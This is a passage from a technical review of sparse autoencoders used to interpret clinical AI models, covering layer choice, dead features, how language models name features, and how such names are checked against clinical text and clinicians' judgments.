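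ĥ_m = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

loss = Σ ‖h − ĥ_m‖², summed over the chosen values of m

The first features in a Matryoshka dictionary must reconstruct the model's activations reasonably well on their own, so they tend to represent broad concepts, while later features represent the details. Mu and Chen trained Matryoshka dictionaries for ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer with groups of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. They also trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries, and used all three kinds to guide further training of the models to predict death. Which kind performed best depended on the model, the layer and the performance measure.

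### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction captures:

explained variance = 1 − Var(h − ĥ) / Var(h)

Sainsbury and colleagues measured it at all ten points in the INSPECT and MIMIC-IV versions of FlatASCEND.

| Point in the model | INSPECT | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
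| 2 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.848 | 0.895 |
| 8 | 0.857 | 0.886 |
| 9 (final output) | 0.860 | 0.884 |

The perfect score at the input means little because the INSPECT vocabulary has only 220 tokens, each starting from a fixed vector. A dictionary of 3,072 features can give each token its own feature, and nearly half of the input features for INSPECT respond to a single type of token. Deeper in the model, attention has mixed each token with its history, and 16 directions are no longer enough.

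On INSPECT, explained variance follows a U-shaped curve across the layers, with its lowest point at layer 6, but on MIMIC-IV it keeps falling to the final output, where it is 0.884. The evidence that layer 6 is special is therefore weaker than the researchers suggest. They describe the same U-shaped curve in both data sets and drew most of their example features from layer 6.

He and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the hidden states with reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The damage was smallest in the first two layers and largest in layers 2 to 4, then declined gradually towards the final layer. The layer that is hardest to reconstruct seems to depend on the model, so researchers have to test several layers.

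An explained variance of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variation outside the dictionary, and this remainder is not just noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), a study of dictionaries for medical text, cites earlier work showing that a linear function of the hidden state can predict much of the error, which suggests that the dictionary has missed some features. If a search finds no feature for delirium, the model may still represent it in the part that the autoencoder failed to capture.

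### How many features, and how many at once

Sainsbury and colleagues also varied the dictionary size and K at layer 6 of the INSPECT model. The table gives the explained variance for each combination.

| Dictionary size | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.669 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| 3,072 | 0.671 | 0.848 | 0.939 |
| 6,144 | 0.672 | 0.851 | 0.941 |

Quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary raised the explained variance by at most 0.009, while quadrupling the number active on each token raised it by about 0.27. This is probably because the vocabulary is so small. Even the smallest dictionary has about seven features per type of token, and the explained variance is limited by how many of them can be active on one token.

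By this measure a K of 32 is clearly better than 16, but it gives the interpreter twice as many features to consider on each token. The researchers settled on 16 as a compromise. Mu and Chen used 64 of 8,192 features per token on clinical notes. A discharge note of 5,000 tokens then produces 320,000 activations, an average of 39 per feature. When they summed the activations over whole notes, more than 95% of the resulting values were non-zero in some configurations, so a dictionary that is sparse for each token can still describe a patient with a large number of features.

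Higher explained variance doesn't always mean a more useful dictionary. In tests by He and colleagues, doubling the number of active features (K) from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better. Mu and Chen varied the dictionary size from 4,096 to 16,384 and K from 32 to 128 for one ClinicalBERT configuration, and the AUC for predicting death stayed between 0.850 and 0.858.

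### Dead features

Some features, called dead features, stop responding to any input during training. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature that is never among the K most active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from the reconstruction error and stays unused. A dictionary of 3,072 features may therefore have far fewer in use.

Sainsbury and colleagues revived dead features by resampling. Every 500 steps, they reset any feature that had not been active in the previous 1,000 steps, using the inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing worst. This lets the feature learn to represent inputs that the dictionary covers poorly. Another method adds a second term to the loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. In Yeo and colleagues' Temporal Island autoencoder, 80% of the 1,280 features were never active without this term, compared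 with 2% with it.

Reviving dead features doesn't eliminate them all when a dictionary is too large. With the same training method, 23.5% of features were dead in a dictionary of 2,560, but almost none were in a dictionary of 640.

Whether a feature is dead also depends on the patients. When Yeo and colleagues applied a dictionary from MIMIC-III to later patients in MIMIC-IV, the number of unused features rose from 26 to 440 out of 1,280. Both groups came from the same hospital, and the model's predictions of death were as good as before.

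### General text or clinical text

Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing power, so anyone studying a note model may prefer to reuse an existing one. He and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries for Qwen3 on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, using 14 data-centre processors. Event models need their own dictionaries, because no general dictionary covers tokens such as LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5. Sainsbury and colleagues trained new dictionaries even when they applied the MIMIC-IV version of FlatASCEND to eICU, and *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries for another event model trained on MIMIC-IV.

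The disadvantage of a borrowed dictionary is that its features represent whatever is common in general text. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the model could name every London borough but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A general dictionary may cover rare diseases and unusual drug combinations no better.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a narrower training set helps by training JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 20 of two general models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They used about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, and compared the results with dictionaries of the same size from Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose set for the same models. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity. Less of their remaining error was linearly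 predictable, so the medical dictionaries had probably missed fewer features. Their features included "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis".

Part of the gain probably comes from testing the medical dictionaries on the kind of text they were trained on. That text was very different from a hospital chart. About 94% of the examples came from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, and the researchers put every example into a uniform format so that the dictionary wouldn't use features to represent layout. Hospital notes contain abbreviations, copied passages and templates, and a dictionary trained on them will have features for all of these, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model relies on templates.

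O'Neill and colleagues' results support the claim that a dictionary trained on a narrow domain learns more of that domain's features than a general dictionary of the same size. They don't support the paper's stronger conclusion, that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires. No study has yet compared a general dictionary with one trained on clinical notes, using the same clinical model and hospital notes.

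Studies that train on hospital text differ greatly in scale. Mu and Chen used about 410 million tokens from 200,000 MIMIC notes (120,000 from MIMIC-III and 80,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV), or around 2,000 tokens per note. Sainsbury and colleagues cite concurrent work by Modi and colleagues (2026) on two much larger medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Modi and colleagues trained on a billion tokens from only 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes. That is 20,000 tokens per note, several times the length of a long discharge summary, so the training probably went over each note repeatedly. Using more tokens makes training more thorough, but only more notes can introduce new diseases and ways of writing.

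### Why bedside measurements need a different design

In an intensive care unit, nurses may record heart rate every hour while the laboratory measures creatinine, a marker of kidney function, once or twice a day. Signs of kidney injury appear over many hours, as creatinine and urea rise and urine output falls. An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each measurement as a separate token. It can assign a feature a strength on each token, but it doesn't identify which measurements and hours belong together.

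Yeo and colleagues showed this problem in an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. A language model labelled each feature after reading the records of the patients in whom that feature was strongest. For one patient who died, the ten strongest features were all active in every patient in the data set. Their labels described this patient as having both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". Each label seems to describe whichever patients happened to rank highest for that feature, and nothing in the feature itself could show that the label was wrong.

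Their alternative, the Temporal Island autoencoder, builds the missing information into the feature. It arranges the hidden states in a grid with one row for each of the 48 hours of a record and one column for each of 135 variables, such as creatinine or a drug dose. Cells without a measurement stay empty. Each of the 1,280 features then has

- a direction, as in an ordinary autoencoder;
- weights for a few variables, at most five in the encoder and three in the decoder;
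- up to four time windows, or "islands".

In hour t, the strength of a feature is

A(t) = ReLU( Σ_v w_v (h(t,v) · d) + b )

where the sum runs over the variables v with a measurement in that hour, w_v is a variable's weight, h(t,v) is the hidden state in that cell, and d is the feature's direction. A time window is a bell-shaped curve with a centre μ and a width σ:

g(t) = exp( −(t − μ)² / (2σ²) )

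If the curve is centred at hour 24 with a width of 3 hours, it equals 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hours 21 and 27, and 0.14 at hours 18 and 30. The autoencoder calculates each patient's centres and widths from A(t). It keeps the 128 strongest of the 5,120 possible windows, multiplies A(t) by them, and uses the result to rebuild the grid. This is similar to TopK, except that it selects periods of time instead of single tokens.

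For the same patient who died, the new design produced a feature for urea and creatinine centred on hour 20, one for urea, creatinine and urine output at hour 33, and one for low consciousness and blood oxygen at hour 46. A clinician can check each of these against the chart.

Some of this tidiness comes from the training objective. The researchers assigned every variable to one or two of ten groups, mostly organ systems, and added a penalty that pushes each feature towards variables from a single group. With the penalty, 91.9% of features had at least two of their three main variables in the same group, compared with 36.9% without it. The neat division by organ system therefore comes mostly from the researchers' grouping and isn't evidence that the model organises patients this way.

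### Faithfulness on five types of model

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the inputs that the model's prediction depends on. Yeo and colleagues trained a second small network, the selector, to choose which features to show for a patient. It learns to pick 64 windows that are enough to recover the model's prediction and whose removal changes that prediction.

The researchers tested how faithful the explanations were by ranking a patient's events by importance, altering the top-ranked ones, and measuring how much the prediction changed. They repeated this for different shares of the events, up to half, and averaged the changes into a score, with higher scores meaning more faithful explanations. They compared the results with those of other methods, including attention weights and several techniques that score each input separately.

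All five models used the same intensive-care data. One was a transformer that sorted each value into a range, as FlatASCEND does, and another was the same transformer with extra training in forecasting later values. STraTS and HyMaTE processed the exact numbers, and BAT worked directly on a grid of times and variables. The table's columns are the three ways of altering an event. The table gives the Temporal Island score first and the best score of any other method second, averaged over MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV and over three outcomes (death, readmission and a stay longer than seven days).

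| Model | Nearest other reading | Event deleted | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with value ranges | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| Same, with extra training | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

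The researchers' main claim is that their method was the most faithful on four of the five models. This holds when they substitute the patient's nearest other reading. When they delete events, the method leads on two models, and when they substitute typical values, it leads on one. All three of these leads are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers reasonably prefer the nearest reading because it produces the most realistic patient, but the method's ranking depends heavily on this choice.

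The method failed on STraTS in every test. Each STraTS layer averages its input with its new result instead of adding them, which the researchers suspect makes the hidden states of different measurements too similar. When they replaced the averaging with the usual addition, the score for predicting death on MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the best other method's 0.050.

Further tests on the first transformer, again for deaths in MIMIC-III, measured how parts of the design affect faithfulness. The full method scored 0.149. Removing the time windows lowered the score slightly, to 0.145, while removing the organ-system penalty raised it to 0.184. Letting each feature use any number of variables lowered it from 0.149 to 0.061. The ordinary TopK autoencoder scored 0.023 with its features ranked by strength and 0.155 with a modified selector that had added information about the variables.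 A selector applied directly to the hidden states, with no dictionary, scored 0.038.

The dictionary therefore contributes to faithfulness, but a Temporal Island dictionary has no clear advantage over an ordinary one when both have a selector. The selector also has an advantage over the comparison methods because its training objective is very close to what the test measures. The time windows and organ groups mainly provide features that people can read, and clinicians gave high ratings to the labels for a sample of these features.

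The faithfulness score fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.130, when the researchers applied the MIMIC-III model, dictionary and selector unchanged to patients admitted from 2014 onwards. The score for attention weights fell from 0.100 to 0.097, and the scores for two methods that trace the prediction back to each input fell by almost half.

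## Naming the features and checking the names

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of unnamed directions. To name a feature, such as FlatASCEND's feature 2187, somebody has to look at the tokens on which it activates strongly and decide what they have in common. Physicians can't do this for 8,192 features, so most researchers have a general language model write the names and then test them.

### The usual procedure

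Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and the autoencoder. For each feature, they keep the passages in which it activated most strongly, usually five to ten. They give these to a language model, often with a few passages in which the feature was inactive, and ask it for a short description of the feature.

Researchers then test the feature's description on passages that were not used to write it. The feature is active in some of these passages and inactive in the others. A language model given only the description and the passages predicts which are which, and the detection score is the share of correct predictions. When the feature is active in half of the passages, random guessing scores 50% on average.

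Suppose a feature responds to the replacement of a worn or blocked part. The table compares three possible names on eight invented passages.

| Passage | Feature active? | "Vehicle repairs" | "Heart-valve surgery" | "Replacing a part or device" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve replacement in 2009 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Mitral valve replaced last year | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Feeding tube changed at the bedside | yes | no | no | yes |
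| Dialysis catheter exchanged | yes | no | no | yes |
| Aortic valve disease, surgery deferred | no | no | yes | no |
| Low potassium, replaced overnight | no | no | no | yes |
| Burned his hand on a car engine | no | yes | no | no |
| Discharged home with a walker | no | no | no | no |
| Detection score | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The last name fails only on potassium, which doctors "replace" by giving more of it.

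The score also depends on the inactive passages. If all four were about diet and physiotherapy, "heart-valve surgery" would score 6 of 8 without being a better name. Researchers usually draw the inactive passages at random, so near misses such as the deferred operation are rare, and names that are slightly off score too high.

### Names that come from the wrong text

Public dictionaries come with feature names, so researchers may be tempted not to check them. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for two Gemma-2 models. The features already had machine-written descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. They still ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through the models and read the passages that activated the most frequently active features.

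Feature 14880 in the middle layer of the smaller model often responded to aortic and mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Neuronpedia labelled it "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and the passages there that activated it most strongly were about replacing things such as drives. Another feature, which Neuronpedia described as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass", which in a hospital usually means a route for blood around a blocked vessel. A third, supposedly about keeping goods in stock, responded to scheduling, communication and discharge arrangements.

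Ahsan and Wallace then had Llama-3.1-70B rename each feature using ten clinical passages that strongly activated it and ten that did not activate it. The model labeled feature 14880 as medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices, and the highway feature as vascular access, dialysis and blood flow.

The old names may have been accurate for web text. The direction inside the model is the same, but the passages that activate it most strongly now come from a different collection. An auditor who found "vehicle maintenance" active in a patient's file would probably dismiss it as noise, and a search of the public list for surgical features would miss it. Names for a clinical model therefore have to come from clinical text. The new names are also tied to their source, the discharge summaries of one Boston hospital. Reading the clinical passages also showed the researchers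 that a feature for Black identity responded to mentions of cocaine.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) measured how much less accurate a feature's name becomes when the text changes. The researchers, who work at the French online medical booking company Doctolib, studied medical search. A search system turns each question or passage into a single list of numbers, called an embedding, and matches questions to passages by comparing embeddings. The researchers used no patient records and trained their dictionary on embeddings of 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature and a set of clinical questions.

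MedGemma named each feature from its five strongest passages, its five strongest questions and two inactive passages. The same model then estimated, from the name alone, how likely the feature was to be active on new texts. The researchers excluded passages from any article used for naming. They scored the names by the correlation between MedGemma's estimates and whether the feature was active, where 0 means that a name has no predictive value and 1 that it predicts perfectly. The correlation was 0.44 on new texts from the same collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. The researchers conclude that the names kept some of their meaning on the other collections, but the correlation was between a quarter and a half lower there, even though those texts were also medical.

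Listing the words most typical of the texts that activate each feature most strongly predicted about as well as using MedGemma's descriptions, scoring 0.439 on the original collection. The descriptions were easier to read.

### What three labelling runs can show

Mu and Chen used MIMIC notes to name the features of ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, which avoided the problem of naming features from the wrong text. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten tokens that activated each feature most strongly, with the surrounding words. Gemini described the concept in a sentence or two, assigned it to one of seven categories, such as clinical, demographic or formatting, and classified it as related or unrelated to death within 30 days.

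Because the answers vary from run to run, the researchers repeated the procedure three times for every feature. They treated a feature as a documentation artefact, to be suppressed in later training, only if all three runs agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

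For one ClinicalBERT dictionary, the three runs gave the same answer to the mortality question for 87.7% of features. For the other 12.3%, only one of the three pairs of runs agreed. The observed agreement between pairs was 0.877 + 0.123/3 = 0.918. About 79.9% of the features counted as related to mortality, and two runs answering yes at random at that rate would agree in 0.799² + 0.201² = 0.679 of cases. This gives a kappa of (0.918 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679), or about 0.74, close to the 0.749 that the researchers report. Across their twelve dictionaries, kappa ranged from 0.707 to 0.749 for the mortality question and from 0.749 to 0.806 for the artefact question.

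These values show good consistency on two yes/no questions. They don't measure whether the three descriptions matched or whether any of them was right. All three runs used the same model, prompt and ten passages, so unrepresentative passages would bias every run in the same way, and if Gemini misread an abbreviation once, it would probably misread it again. All three runs could easily have produced "vehicle repairs" from Neuronpedia's passages.

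Gemini also appears to have used a lenient standard for mortality. Depending on the dictionary, it labeled 71% to 80% of all features as related to death within 30 days. The prompt stated that the model under study predicts this outcome, and almost any finding in a discharge note is relevant to survival in some way. Kappa corrects for how often the answer is yes, but not for a standard that is too loose.

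Mu and Chen added a second safeguard for diagnoses. Gemini produced search terms, the researchers looked these up in the official list of ICD-10 codes, and Gemini could choose only from the results, which stopped it from inventing codes. Roughly half of the features received a code, but the codes don't fit some of the features that the researchers list as most influential.

| Description of the feature | Words in a strong passage | Assigned code and its official meaning |
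|---|---|---|
| Walks independently | "ambulatory - independent" | M62.3, immobility syndrome |
| Bodily functions intact | "attention / concentration: grossly intact" | R41.82, altered mental status |
| Soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds | "soft, nt, nd, normal" | R19.1, abnormal bowel sounds |
| New or worsening symptoms | "worsening pain, / drainage" | J44.1, a flare-up of chronic lung disease |

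ICD-10 mainly lists health problems, so a search for a normal finding tends to return the nearest abnormality, which is the opposite of what the feature responds to. In the last row, the passage also mentions a temperature above 101.5 and reads like discharge advice on when to call the doctor. This feature is still named "COPD exacerbation" in the main results, after the lung disease code.

The prompt may have added to the problem because it told Gemini to take search terms from the visible medical context even if the feature detected formatting. A feature for layout could therefore still receive a diagnosis. For example, the strong passage for one feature is "major surgical or invasive procedure", a standard heading in MIMIC discharge summaries. Gemini described the feature as the presence or absence of major surgery, and the feature received a code for complications of surgery. Mu and Chen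 acknowledge that annotation by clinicians would be a stronger check.

### Clinicians as judges

Wu and colleagues ran an early check of this kind in their 2024 study of automatic ICD coding. They showed a licensed physician and a medical trainee the four tokens that activated a feature most strongly, each with its surrounding words, plus a random token from elsewhere, and asked them to pick out the random one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The raters succeeded for 49% of features from one kind of sparse autoencoder and 56% from another, with 100 samples for each.

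The comparison methods scored 41% to 45%, far above 20%, including 44% for an encoder with random weights. A feature's strongest tokens can look alike simply because the same word appears several times, even if the encoder has learned nothing. With 100 samples, the gap between 49% and 44% could easily be chance, while the gap between 56% and 44% is more suggestive of a real difference. The test measures whether a feature's strongest tokens belong together, which a good name requires, but it doesn't involve any names.

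Yeo and colleagues used a language model to name the features of their Temporal Island dictionary. Four hospital clinicians with at least ten years of experience then each rated 30 of these names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). The clinicians' average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40. Of the 120 ratings, 94 were a 4 or a 5, and none was a 1.

However, the clinicians often disagreed about which names were good. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of raters. Six of the 30 names received a 2 from at least one clinician. Some of these were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for a feature whose variables couldn't distinguish shock caused by the heart from other kinds. Others described a patient as stable although the examples were mixed.

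The clinicians judged each name from the same evidence the language model had used: the feature's three main variables, its association with death and up to ten patients in whom it was most active. The high averages therefore suggest that the names summarised those patients fairly, but they don't show whether the names would fit other patients in whom the features were active. A fair summary can also leave out part of what a feature responds to. For example, the feature for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, also gave weight to a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients more often had severe acidosis.

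Plausible feature names make explanations more convincing whether or not the names are right. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write explanations of individual predictions, either from their named features or from a list of scores for single measurements. A second language model judged which explanation had better reasoning about clinical concepts. It chose the one based on named features in 33 of 50 cases and the one based on scores in 15, with two ties. A panel of four clinicians also tended to favor the named features. When the researchers removed the names, the features no longer had a clear advantage. They warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

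Bouchacourt and Brison gave five clinicians a harder task, which was to read a feature's description and a passage and predict, on a four-point scale, whether the feature would be active there. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were passages where they missed an active feature. This is the best evidence from human readers that a feature's name can be informative. But the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 that had scored highest in the automatic test, out of about 2,400, so the result applies only to roughly the top 2.5% of the dictionary.

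### What the strongest passages leave out

All of these names come from the passages where a feature is strongest, which are a tiny fraction of its activations. In Mu and Chen's dictionaries, 64 of 8,192 features are active on each token, so an average feature is active on one token in 128, or 3.2 million times over 410 million training tokens. Gemini received ten of these activations, about three in every million.

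A feature's weaker activations may look quite different from its strongest ones. For example, the ten strongest passages for a feature might all describe septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure caused by infection. At a tenth of that strength, the feature might respond to any mention of low blood pressure, including in a patient who felt dizzy after standing up. Most patients with an active "septic shock" feature would then have no infection. FlatASCEND's feature 2187 has this problem, since most of its activations are on tokens other than high troponin.

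One feature in the search examples from Bouchacourt and Brison probably has too narrow a name. A question about the impact of kidney stones on quality of life activated a feature named "pandemic impact" at a strength of 0.23, compared with 0.58 for "quality of life". The feature probably responds to studies of impact in general, and the passages that activated it most strongly happened to be about a pandemic.

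A feature's name can also be broader than what the feature detects. In another search, about monitoring newborns who take retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), the passage with the answer recommended testing blood fats and liver function every three months. The features "laboratory" and "surveillance" were both zero on this passage, apparently because it contained neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring". These features seem to respond to particular words more than to the ideas they are named for.

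Testing a name on both strong and weak activations helps expose such problems. Ahsan and Wallace drew 15 test passages from each of the top, middle and bottom thirds of a feature's strengths. In their main test, Bouchacourt and Brison counted a feature as active only if it was among the 20 strongest of the 64 active on a text. When they included all 64, MedGemma's estimates fell as the feature's rank fell. They interpret this as a sign that names also help predict how strong a feature will be. It also means the names fit weaker activations less well.

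### Testing a name on chosen texts

Another approach is to write down in advance which texts a correctly named feature should and shouldn't respond to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for their organ-system features. They named each feature after the ICD chapter it separated best, avoiding machine-written names because these add errors. For each chapter, they took the ten features with the highest AUC and counted how many were active on four kinds of text besides the chapter's own discharge notes. The table gives the averages over the 17 chapters for the Qwen models.

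| Model | Bare diagnosis | Chapter title | Notes from a neighbouring chapter | Non-clinical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.7 | not reported | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| II-Medical-8B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

A bare diagnosis, such as "acute myocardial infarction" with no other text, activates only two or three of the ten features. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative.

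Text length may explain part of this result. A feature active on one token in 500 would have a 98% chance of being active at least once in a 2,000-token note, but only a 2% chance in a ten-token label or sentence. The non-clinical control has only 15 short sentences about geography, sports and food, and a feature that responds to any hospital text would pass it.

Notes from a neighbouring chapter are a better control because they have the same length and style. For example, on average, fewer than one of ten circulatory features was active on respiratory notes. The researchers report that all ten features are active on their own chapter's notes, but this follows from how they selected the features and probably doesn't mean that every feature was active on every note. If a feature were active on every note in its chapter and on 3% to 6% of neighbouring notes, it would separate the two groups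 with an AUC of at least 0.94. The best single features in the Qwen models reached 0.80 to 0.92, although that was against all other chapters.

A feature could pass every part of this test and still be wrongly named "circulatory disease". For example, a cardiology ward may use its own discharge template, with its own headings and standard instructions. A feature that responds to this template would be active on circulatory notes and inactive on respiratory notes, bare diagnoses, chapter titles and sentences about food.

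## Reading drug, laboratory and diagnosis features

Even when a feature has an accurate name, the reader has to decide what its activation implies about the patient. A clinician who sees a feature for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol in a patient's file will probably want to know whether the patient was on a ventilator, and the drug tokens alone aren't enough to tell. Similarly, a laboratory feature alone doesn't establish the state of an organ, and a diagnosis feature alone doesn't establish that the patient has the disease.

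### What features respond to at different depths

Sainsbury and colleagues counted how many types of token activate each feature in the INSPECT version of FlatASCEND. They compared the dictionary at the input, which they call layer 0, with the one at layer 6.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
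| Features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Average category entropy | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Entropy measures how widely a feature's activations spread over categories such as laboratory results, drugs and diagnoses. If p_c is the share of activations in category c, then

entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Entropy is 0 when all of a feature's activations fall in one category and 0.42 when they split 85% to 15% between two. Layer-6 features average 0.43, so they are still fairly concentrated. For 92.2% of them, a single category accounts for more than half of the activations.

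The researchers describe the change as a progression from token detectors to distributed clinical concepts, but part of it may simply come from attention mixing information across tokens. By layer 6, attention has brought information from earlier events into each hidden state, so a feature for a recent high troponin could be active on the sodium result that follows. Its count of token types would rise without the concept becoming more abstract. Attention also mixes tokens in a model with random weights, so a dictionary trained on such a model would show how much of the rise comes from mixing alone, but the study doesn't include this control.

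The researchers describe five layer-6 features in detail. Four come from the MIMIC-IV model, and feature 31 comes from the INSPECT model.

| Feature | Main token | Other tokens | What an activation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 696 | Benzodiazepine | Opioids, propofol | The patient received a sedating drug |
| 2187 | Troponin T, top fifth (30% of activations) | High white cell count, electrolyte replacement | One of several abnormal results or treatments, most often high troponin |
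| 658 | White cell count, top fifth | Antibiotics, fluids, vasopressors (32 token types in all) | A high white cell count or treatment that often accompanies it |
| 60 | Warfarin (84%) | Other blood thinners, INR results | Warfarin, or something closely tied to it, is in the record |
| 31 | Sodium, middle fifth | Laboratory results only | A laboratory result, usually mid-range sodium |

These five features were chosen because their activations were concentrated in one category, so they are probably tidier than most. Since only about a fifth of features recur when the dictionary is retrained, the feature numbers identify entries in one dictionary, not fixed parts of the model.

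Feature 60 is the easiest to interpret and probably the least useful, because the drug list gives nearly the same information. The remaining 16% of its activations include results for INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Doctors use INR to adjust the warfarin dose. The feature may represent treatment with blood thinners in general, or it may respond to whatever tends to appear near warfarin in a record. Ablating the INR features had no clear effect, so that result doesn't show which interpretation is right.

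The researchers' label for feature 31, "normal-range sodium", is broader than their evidence supports. Normal sodium is about 135 to 145 mmol/L, and most outpatients are in that range, so the second and fourth fifths are probably mostly normal too. A feature for normal sodium should respond about equally to the second, third and fourth fifths, but feature 31 responds mainly to the third.

### The sedation feature

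Sainsbury and colleagues interpret feature 696 as the continuous sedation of ventilated patients in intensive care. However, each token has its own hidden state, so the list of main tokens shows only that the feature is active on benzodiazepine, opioid and propofol tokens, not that any patient received all three. A feature that responded to any sedating drug, in any patient, would produce the same list.

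Researchers could test whether the feature represents the combination of all three drugs by dividing the benzodiazepine tokens according to whether an opioid and propofol came shortly before. If it represents the combination, the feature should be much stronger on the tokens that follow both drugs.

Even if the feature passed this test, the combination could mean several things.

| Reading | What the feature should then do | Data needed |
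|---|---|---|
| Ventilated patient | Stay active in ventilated patients who receive other sedatives | Ventilator settings and dates |
| Unit protocol | Differ between units, or over time, in equally ill patients | Unit, admission period, severity of illness |
| Order set | Respond to drugs ordered in the same minute, even if nurses never gave one of them | Order times and records of doses given |
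| Drug interaction | Track harm beyond the sum of the drugs' separate effects | Doses, breathing rate and oxygen level in patients without a ventilator |

An order set is a preset list of orders that a doctor can place in one step. Several of these readings may be true at once, since a unit may use an order set to carry out its sedation protocol for ventilated patients. Patients who fit one reading but not another help distinguish them. Suppose the feature's average strength is 4.0 in ventilated patients who receive the three drugs, 0.5 in ventilated patients on other sedatives, and 3.8 in patients who receive the three drugs briefly for a procedure and never need a ventilator. The feature would then be tracking the drugs, and the label "ventilated patient" would be wrong for the last group.

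Researchers can't settle this question with FlatASCEND's vocabulary because it has no ventilator token and its class tokens merge very different uses. A benzodiazepine token, for example, may stand for a continuous infusion in intensive care or a tablet for alcohol withdrawal. But MIMIC-IV records ventilation and the doses nurses gave, so researchers could run several of these tests on the same patients.

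### Why drugs given together reflect prescribing practice

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. One describes how often doctors prescribe drugs A and B together, compared with what would happen if the two choices were independent:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The other describes whether the drugs change each other's effects. If R is the risk of some harm with both drugs, one drug or neither, then

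interaction = R(both) − R(A only) − R(B only) + R(neither)

In an invented set of 1,000 hospital stays, 400 include an opioid and 300 include a benzodiazepine. If the two drugs were prescribed independently, 120 stays would include both. If 240 do, the lift is 240 / 120 = 2. If the risk of dangerously slow breathing is 1% with neither drug, 4% with only the opioid, 3% with only the benzodiazepine and 12% with both, the interaction is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 percentage points.

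The lift and the interaction do not determine each other. Opioids and benzodiazepines suppress breathing more strongly together, and doctors who know this may avoid combining them in patients who breathe on their own, which would lower the lift but leave the interaction unchanged. In ventilated patients the machine does the breathing, so doctors combine the drugs freely.

FlatASCEND learns to predict the next event, and a high lift helps it do that. The autoencoder's training also favours features that combine items that often occur together. Neither objective requires the model to represent what the drugs do in the body. Propofol is combined with opioids because opioids relieve pain and propofol doesn't, but the model has access only to the resulting prescribing habit. The same limitation led the model to predict that insulin raises glucose.

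Finding out what a drug does requires comparing similar patients who did and didn't receive it, preferably in a trial. Feature 696 could help researchers find patients for such a comparison. They would find far fewer with it at a hospital that sedates most patients with dexmedetomidine, another sedative, even though the drugs act on the body the same way there as elsewhere.

### Drug features learned from text

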